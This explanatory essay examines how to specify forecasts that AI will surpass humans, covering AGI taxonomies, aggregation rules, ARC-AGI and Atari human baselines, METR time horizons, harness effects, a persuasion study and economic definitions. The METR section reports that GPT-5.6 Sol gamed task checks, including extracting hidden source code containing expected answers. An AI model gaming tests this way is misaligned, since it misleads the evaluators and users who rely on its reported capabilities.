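Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to a definition that compares machines with people. They classified systems by performance, measured against people, and by generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches that performance. They filled in their table of these classifications in September 2023.

| Level | Performance | A narrow example | A general example in 2023 |
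|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

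For each task, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English essays are compared only with those of fluent writers. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but may do better or worse on the rest. For example, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging because it fell short of Competent on most other tasks.

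The table can stop two people from arguing about "AGI" when one means Level 2 and the other means Level 5, but we can't yet use it to settle a forecast. Morris and colleagues criticised an earlier definition of Legg's for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?", but they mostly answered only the second question. They gave no list of tasks and no number for "most", and said that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tests. If "most" means more than half, a Level 5 general system could outperform every person on 51% of tasks and be very bad at the other 49%.

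### Ten domains from psychology

A taxonomy of human abilities gives a forecaster a definite number of areas in which to compare machines with humans. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), José Hernández-Orallo defined a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well in a range of information-processing tasks. One drawback he noted of measuring abilities is that the tasks are no longer clearly defined. For example, someone has to decide which puzzles represent "reasoning".

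*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its choice of which abilities to test is based largely on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Many intelligence tests for people are also based on it. The paper takes ten domains from the theory, adapts human tests to measure them, and gives each domain 10% of the total score. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

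| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

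GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. One test of memory storage is to ask for a summary of the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. GPT-5 also scored low on retrieval because it often made things up. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two systems, so the published scores don't show how newer ones would perform.

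The test is a set of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, so developers can't pass by training on one fixed set of questions. But two graders can give the same system different scores, so a forecast of "80% by 2028" also needs to name the grader.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and acknowledged that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Nobody can adjust the psychological theory to suit an AI system, because it comes from outside AI research, but researchers still choose the weights, how to adapt the human tests and how to combine the scores. Within the ten domains, for example, calculus is worth 2% of the total and planning only 1%.

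Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list of sixteen broad abilities from the same theory. That list combines long-term storage and retrieval in one entry, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two domains. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Keeping them separate and doubling the weight of storage to 20% would lower it to 51%.

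The weights don't affect what counts as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks in all ten domains. They do affect claims about progress, such as "more than halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommended reporting all ten scores.

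### "Any", "most", "every" and "average"

Even once the domains are fixed, whether a machine counts as surpassing people can depend on how the forecaster combines its scores across them. Suppose a machine has the following scores, on a scale where people score 100 in each domain.

| Domain | Machine |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 150 |
| Mathematics | 140 |
| Reading and writing | 130 |
| Reasoning | 110 |
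| Hearing | 110 |
| Vision | 105 |
| Planning | 105 |
| Understanding other people | 90 |
| Learning on the job | 50 |
| Manual skill | 40 |

The scores are invented. Whether this machine surpasses people depends on the rule.

| Rule | Result | Surpasses people? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one domain | Ahead in 7 | Yes |
| Most domains | Ahead in 7 of 10 | Yes |
| Average score | 1,030 ÷ 10 = 103 | Yes |
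| Every domain | Behind in 3 | No |

Now raise the weight of manual skill from 10% to 15% and let the other nine domains share the remaining 85% equally. Their average is 110, so the machine's new score is

$$0.85 \times 110 + 0.15 \times 40 = 99.5$$

and it no longer surpasses people on average. The machine is exactly the same as before. The generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half its weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four cognitive domains. With half the weight on manual skill, the invented machine would score 75.

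Counting domains without weights doesn't avoid the problem. If someone splits manual skill into walking, lifting, sewing, cooking and driving, and the machine is bad at all five, it goes from leading in 7 of 10 domains to leading in 7 of 14, which is no longer most of them.

A machine that is ahead of people in every domain is also ahead in most domains and on average. But it can lead in most domains without leading on average, or the reverse. If people score 100 in each of ten domains, a machine that scores 101 in nine and 50 in the tenth averages less than 96. A machine that scores 300 in one domain and 80 in the other nine averages 102, although people are better in nine of the ten.

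"Any" is best avoided, because it can mean "at least one" or "every". When Moravec wrote that robots would outperform people "in any conceivable area of endeavor", he meant every area. But if someone asks whether a machine can outperform people in any area, the answer is already yes, because a pocket calculator outperforms them at arithmetic. "Virtually all" is also imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest", but they don't say how many exceptions are allowed or whose interest counts.

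Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected to averages because excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. He recalculated the scores from the ten-domain test using several kinds of average in which weak domains count more heavily. One was the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. In an earlier set of figures, GPT-5's ordinary average was 58% and its geometric mean was 16%. Fourati's preferred score, which combines a range of averages from lenient to strict, was 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

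Fourati's objection is sound, but his results depend heavily on how he handled zeros. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's scores give his 16% if the zero for memory storage becomes a millionth of full marks, but about 31% if it becomes a thousandth. He also argued that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of it scored about 10% and 18%. That is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities.

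An "every domain" rule needs no weights, and an AI can't pass it by excelling at only a few things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's more recent framework, uses this rule. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty and no total score. According to the paper, a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. The paper also describes two higher standards, which are scoring above the median in all ten faculties and scoring at the 99th percentile in all ten. It includes no results for real systems, and it notes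 that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still largely missing.

Most people would fail the standard "above the median in all ten". If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but it must be well below half unless the faculties are almost perfectly correlated. For the same reason, a system just above the median in everything would beat half of people at each faculty, but many of those people would still beat it at another.

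The rule also becomes stricter as testers add tests. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a level only if it passes in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests. One badly made set could therefore keep a system from reaching a level even if it is better than people at everything the tests were meant to measure.

### Do physical tasks belong?

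Moravec's forecasts included physical work, but most recent definitions of AGI leave it out. Morris and colleagues thought that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. They noted that robots lagged behind other kinds of AI, and that a system might need a body to learn some things about the world. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded movement and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Burnell and colleagues included control of a body or robot in their taxonomy of abilities, but left out the details of touch and smell because it was unclear how much these senses matter for intelligence.

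A forecast about thinking can reasonably leave out physical tasks. But if Moravec's paradox is right, leaving them out removes some of the tasks where machines are most likely to fall short, so the predicted date should be earlier. A forecast that machines will surpass people at *everything* has to include physical tasks.

The line between mental and physical tasks is hard to draw. The ten-domain test includes moving a mouse pointer quickly and a question about which way to pull a zip to close a suitcase. Surgery and driving need both mind and body. Testers could separate the two by letting a person operate, by remote control, the same robot the AI controls. If the person can fold a shirt with the robot's arms and the AI can't, the problem is the AI's control rather than the arms.

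### One system or a collection?

"Machines will surpass humans in every domain" can mean that one machine will be better than people in all of them, or that each domain will have some machine that is better, perhaps a different one each time. The second claim is weaker and could come true much earlier. A chess program, a protein program and a translation program could each beat everyone at one task before any single machine could do all three.

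A collection of specialist programs can become a single system if another program sends each task to the right one. This works well when each task belongs to one domain, but it may fail on a task that mixes several, such as attending a meeting, reading the contract discussed there and deciding whether to sign.

Hendrycks and colleagues were wary of such combinations and used the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, such as an AI that searches the internet because it can't reliably recall facts. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that they chose arbitrarily which of these cases to rule out. They barred outside tools from the memory tests but let GPT-5 reason step by step in writing, which also uses a strength to make up for a weakness. The post describes an imaginary AI with four parts that are each stupid alone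 but together think as well as a person. According to the post, a good definition would count this AI as an AGI, but the ten-domain test would fail it.

This imaginary AI might not fail the test, since a grader could treat the four parts as one system. The complaint about tools is stronger. If an AI can summarise yesterday's draft of a novel because it saved notes in a file, a user may not care that the memory is outside the model. But anyone who wants to know why a system fails at long projects has good reason to test its memory without the file.

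Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what users get and developers often don't disclose how its parts fit together. They acknowledged that this can be like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They wrote that, at the least, the people it is compared with should have the same tools.

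A forecaster can word a prediction so that it is mostly clear whether several programs count as one machine. The prediction could allow any combination of programs, provided that someone assembles it before the test, the same combination takes every part, and no person chooses which program handles which task. A forecaster who expects only a set of separate, specialized machines should say so, because that prediction can come true without a single machine that can do everything.

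## Better than which people, and by what measure?

After choosing the tasks and the machine, a forecaster still has to choose which people to compare the machine with. "Humans" could mean a random adult, the median worker in a trade, an expert, the world record holder, a team, or a person with AI tools. A machine might overtake a random adult years before it overtakes the record holder. Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI compare machines with adults who have the relevant skill, but many tests compare them with whoever signed up to take part.

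### Two human levels on one test

The ARC-AGI tests began as visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When the nonprofit ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version, ARC-AGI-2, it listed two scores for people, 100% and 60%.

The 100% means that at least two testers solved each puzzle within two attempts. The 60% is the average tester's score. Both can be true of the same people. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is

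$$1 - 0.4^{10} - 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^{9} \approx 0.998$$

The 100% was also guaranteed in advance, because a candidate puzzle went forward only if at least two people had solved all or part of it (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). It doesn't mean that any one person solved every puzzle.

The human average is also less reliable than it looks. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people, who succeeded in 62% of their attempts, including attempts at puzzles left out of the final test. For the puzzles in the test, the success rate was 66% when they pooled all attempts and 75% when they grouped attempts by puzzle. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones. Viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping it after that lowered the average. A machine that scored 70% would be above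 three of these averages (60%, 62% and 66%) and below the fourth (75%).

The human figures for the original ARC-AGI also mix individuals and groups. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the benchmark's private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) gives a similar figure, 98.8%, but that is the share of puzzles that at least one of about ten online volunteers solved. The average person in ARC Prize's table scored 64.2%.

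ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games that come without instructions. It also measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level that the player finishes, the score is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is the number in the human baseline. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a program for playing such games, sets out the full calculation, in which later levels count for more and unfinished ones score zero. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level.

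At first, *h* was the number of actions the second-best tester took. In April 2026 it became the median tester's number, partly because one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result, as ARC Prize explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Suppose that on some level the second-best tester took 20 actions, the median tester 30 and a machine 40. The machine scores (20/40)² = 25% under the old rule and (30/40)² = 56% under the new one. ARC Prize reported that overall scores rose by only half a percentage point. But *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that the same update introduced new versions of fifteen games, so scores from before and after it can't safely be compared.

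The "median tester" is the median of those who finished the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one. In its table for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. Only 2 of 14 people finished one of the games, so the baseline for its last level uses just their results. From the same logs, OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48%. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore mean 48% or 100%.

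### The tester and the world record

AI researchers had the same trouble earlier with Atari video games. They trained programs on dozens of these games, and because a good score might be 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another, they put every game on a common scale. The human-normalised score is

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A program that presses buttons at random scores 0%, and the human tester scores 100%. According to *GDI* (2021), the 2015 program DQN was the first to reach human level in many games by this measure.

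But the tester played like a beginner. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the world records on the same scale and found a median of 4,400%, compared with 200% for Rainbow, a leading program at the time. The table shows one game with invented scores that match those two medians.

| Player | Points | Tester counts as 100% | World record counts as 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
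| Random button presses | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Human tester | 1,100 | 100% | 2.3% |
| Program | 2,100 | 200% | 4.5% |
| World record | 44,100 | 4,400% | 100% |

Measured against the tester, the program gets (2,100 − 100) ÷ (1,100 − 100), or 200%, and looks superhuman. Measured against the record holder, it gets 2,000 ÷ 44,000, or 4.5%.

Averages over many games can mislead further. The mean of the world records was 99,300%, more than twenty times their median, so a few games must have had enormous percentages. Percentages get that large when the tester barely beats random play. If the tester in the table had scored 110 points instead of 1,100, the same program would get 20,000%.

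In 2020 the developers of a later program claimed superhuman performance because it beat the tester in all 57 games of the usual set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) called such claims misleading and proposed world records as the baseline. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which a program breaks the record, so one huge score can't make up for failures in other games. This is a much better test of "superhuman", but a record is a strange human baseline because it is the best result from an unknown number of attempts by devoted players, and it can rise before the forecast is resolved.

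### Experts, teams and people who use AI

For skilled work, testers have to recruit people who can do it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, used 24 people with research experience in the subject of their tasks. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. They then had the same time and computing budgets as the AI systems, and the same AI model to write their code.

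At least two experts attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt, which is a higher standard than a single expert's attempt. If two experts and a machine are equally good and luck decides who does best, the machine comes first only a third of the time. With ten experts, it comes first one time in eleven. A machine that beats this kind of baseline half the time is therefore better than a typical expert in the group.

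The experts could not use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results. This restriction suits a comparison of human judgement with a machine's, but is less suited to testing a forecast that machines will replace researchers, because researchers at work can use whatever AI is available. A baseline of people with AI also rises as the AI improves. If a researcher can submit the machine's own answer, the machine alone can do better than the researcher using it only when she wrongly overrules it.

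Most tests of AI don't compare it with people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. When a test does include a human baseline, readers need to know who the people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, how the developers recruited them, and how the people's test differed from the machine's.

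### Ahead on accuracy, behind on cost

Even with the same people and tasks, the metric can change who wins. Suppose a translator makes two mistakes in each of ten contracts, while a program makes none in nine of them and 30 in the tenth. The program has a win rate of 90%, but it makes 30 mistakes to the translator's 20. If it finishes in a minute, it also wins on speed. Testers often use win rates where there is no answer key, as in GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI output with professionals' work.

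In ARC Prize's 2025 table, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model was more accurate than the average person on the original ARC-AGI but cost about twelve times as much. The model scored 75.7% at about $200 a puzzle, while the average person scored 64.2% at $17 a puzzle, much of which was a fee for showing up. The people and the model worked on different sets of puzzles, so the model's lead of about eleven points is only approximate. With far more computing, the model scored 88% at an estimated $20,000 a puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people, so the model would have fallen short even on these puzzles.

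### Success half the time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that specifies how often a model must succeed. It gives the model more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it took people. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) pointed out that this isn't the time the model spends running. Two models could have the same horizon even if one finished a two-hour task in ten minutes and the other took five hours.

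To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus cuts the task length by more than four fifths. These two points give a β of about 0.8, and the curve through them reaches 90% at about nine minutes and 99% at about thirty seconds. METR didn't publish those two figures, and the curve may not be accurate so far from the reported points.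 Still, someone who needs a task done correctly 99 times in 100 would be unwise to plan around the two-hour figure.

The required success rate can also change which model leads. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, while o3 had 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 led with 20 minutes each.

A time horizon uses people's completion times to measure how difficult tasks are, not to measure whether a machine is better than people. At its 50% horizon, a model fails half the tasks that took people that long to complete, and the horizon doesn't show how often other people would have failed them.

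Scoring rules also matter, because a model can pass a task's checks without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways from the same test runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
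|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An estimate of 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours would mean the model could do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours. METR noted that other benchmarks and the long-term trend did not put the model far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest figure hard to believe.

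Counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule if the forecast is about whether the model will do the work as asked, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it stopped cheating. A prediction of a 100-hour horizon is underspecified unless the forecaster states how cheating will be counted. Judges would already have disagreed about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that horizon.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs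 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model's long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be weak evidence of how well it does tasks that need judgement.

The writer Ramez Naam made a broader version of this complaint on the same day in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argued that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because testers can mark them mechanically. He cited OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only one company over a few months, but many forecasts are about this kind of work.

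### The software around the model

To play a game, a language model needs other software, which AI developers call a harness, to show it the screen and pass on its moves. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published a best score for each on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, including these.

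| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW noted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

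OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long enough. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its main point.

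Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for ranking models from different companies because it is the same for all of them. The adapter seems closer to equal conditions for comparing a model with people, since the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. But ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. It also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own code. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

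With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The overall score is capped at 100%, so it can't show a lead of that size. Whether Astra surpasses humans again depends on which humans it is compared with. Its 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, though the two scores come from different games, but well below the 100% that represents the median finisher. Astra reaches the median finisher's level only with the adapter.

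Astra was still expensive. ARC Prize used 55 games for this test, according to *Schema* (2026), so the 99.9% run, at $18,817, cost about $342 a game. People cost $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. If they finished 42% of the games, as they did in the public set, each finished game cost about $35, a tenth of Astra's price. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. By that measure Astra cost about half a million times as much as a person, though people don't work for that little.

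ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported similar doubts among researchers.

### A claim that names its people

"AI is more persuasive than humans" leaves the same details unspecified as "machines will surpass humans". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, specifies them. The paper, first released in June 2026 and later revised, covers four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. The first three experiments, on political attitudes, had the following terms.

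| Detail | What Hackenburg and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Machines | Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by giving information |
| People | Five groups, from random online workers to elite debaters |
| Domain | Text conversations with strangers about ten UK policy proposals |
| Metric | Change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral |
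| Threshold | A statistically significant lead over each group's average |
| Date | October 2025 to May 2026 |
| Judge | The people on the receiving end, who didn't know whether they were talking to an AI |

The researchers worked to give the humans a good chance. They picked one group through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, four of them world champions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour.

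| Group | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, they had trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. They narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

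A few people could be much more persuasive than their group's average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The best individual, a coached debater, shifted agreement by 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI's average. This supports the claim that the AI was more persuasive than even the best individual, though only among the people in the study.

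The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The AI's lead came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The unrestricted comparison is the relevant one for a campaign that wants to change minds by text message,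 because the campaign wouldn't slow the AI down. But the study does not show that the AI argues better than a debater when both write at similar length and pace.

Making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people were poor at telling which ones were false. Scoring higher on persuasion is therefore not evidence of being more honest or accurate.

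The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This reduced the AI's lead to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A prediction that AI will be more persuasive than people therefore needs to specify how long after the conversation the effect will be measured, as well as the metric.

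The results do not extend to speech or to meetings face to face, where a person's voice, standing and sympathy may count for more. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Everyone in the study was writing to a stranger, so neither the debaters nor the AI started with the trust that a doctor has when she texts her own patient.

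## How do economic measures of people differ from other measures?

An economic measure compares machines and people by the paid work they do, the price of that work or the income it earns. Some of the best-known definitions of AGI are economic measures. Their results can change when prices change, even if no machine has become better or worse. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used a different kind of measure. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, but their pay was not a factor in deciding whether they or the AI won.

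A person's ability, their output, the price of that output, and their moral worth are four separate things. A translator might make two mistakes per contract, translate 40 pages a week, and sell them for $25 a page, or $1,000 in total. If she takes a month off, she produces nothing but can still translate as well as before. If a program starts to translate contracts for a few cents a page, her pages will sell for less, even though they are as accurate as ever. Her moral worth, which makes it wrong to cheat her or leave her to drown, doesn't change in either case.

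### OpenAI's definition, word by word

OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone judging whether a system meets this definition would have to interpret almost every word of it.

- "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at the controls, but it doesn't settle how much supervision a judge should allow. A junior accountant may work alone for days and still have a manager who checks the accounts.
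- "Systems" could mean one machine that does all the work or a different one for each job.
- "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Unlike the definition of HLMI, the charter has no condition about cost. A system that drafted slightly better contracts than a lawyer at a hundred times the fee might qualify, though nobody would use it.
- "Humans" could be the people who now do the work, the best of them, or people with AI tools of their own.
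- "Most" needs a unit. Suppose 60 workers earn $30,000 each and 40 earn $100,000. A machine that outperforms only the 60 is better than most workers, but their wages come to $1.8 million out of $5.8 million, or 31%.
- "Economically valuable" presumably means that somebody pays for it, so the definition covers plumbing and nursing as well as desk work.
- "Work" could mean jobs or tasks. A machine that can do 60% of the tasks in every job can do most tasks, but it can't do a single whole job.

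In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun with GPT-6 Astra. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions exposed serious flaws in such claims. One definition refers to economically valuable work, and she said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what societies choose to reward. If she is right, a new licensing law or minimum wage could change whether a machine counts as an AGI. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", but Johnson thought this was no easier to measure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the term legal consequences.

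### The farming objection

More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, and fewer than 2% of British workers farm. Tractors and combine harvesters therefore outperform people at what used to be the majority of economically valuable work, but they don't outperform people at most of the work that is economically valuable today.

The objection shows that "most" could refer either to the work that people are paid for when someone makes the prediction or to the work that still has a high price after the economy has adjusted to the machines.

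The two can give very different results. Imagine an economy with ten tasks, each of which people buy once a day for $100. A machine learns to do six of them better than any person, and competition pushes the price of those six down to $1. At the old prices, the machine outperforms people at

$$\frac{6 \times 100}{10 \times 100} = 60\%$$

of economically valuable work. At the new prices, the figure is

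$$\frac{6 \times 1}{6 \times 1 + 4 \times 100} = \frac{6}{406} \approx 1.5\%$$

The machine's ability is the same in both calculations.

People would probably buy more of a service once it became so cheap. If they bought ten times as much of all six, the machine's share would rise to $60 out of $460, or 13%. They would have to buy about 67 times as much to bring it to half. If they bought no more than before, a machine that did nine of the ten tasks would have a share of $9 out of $109, or about 8%, and the share would jump to 100% only when it took over the last task. So if machines are cheap and prices have adjusted, a machine may have to do almost everything before it does "most" economically valuable work.

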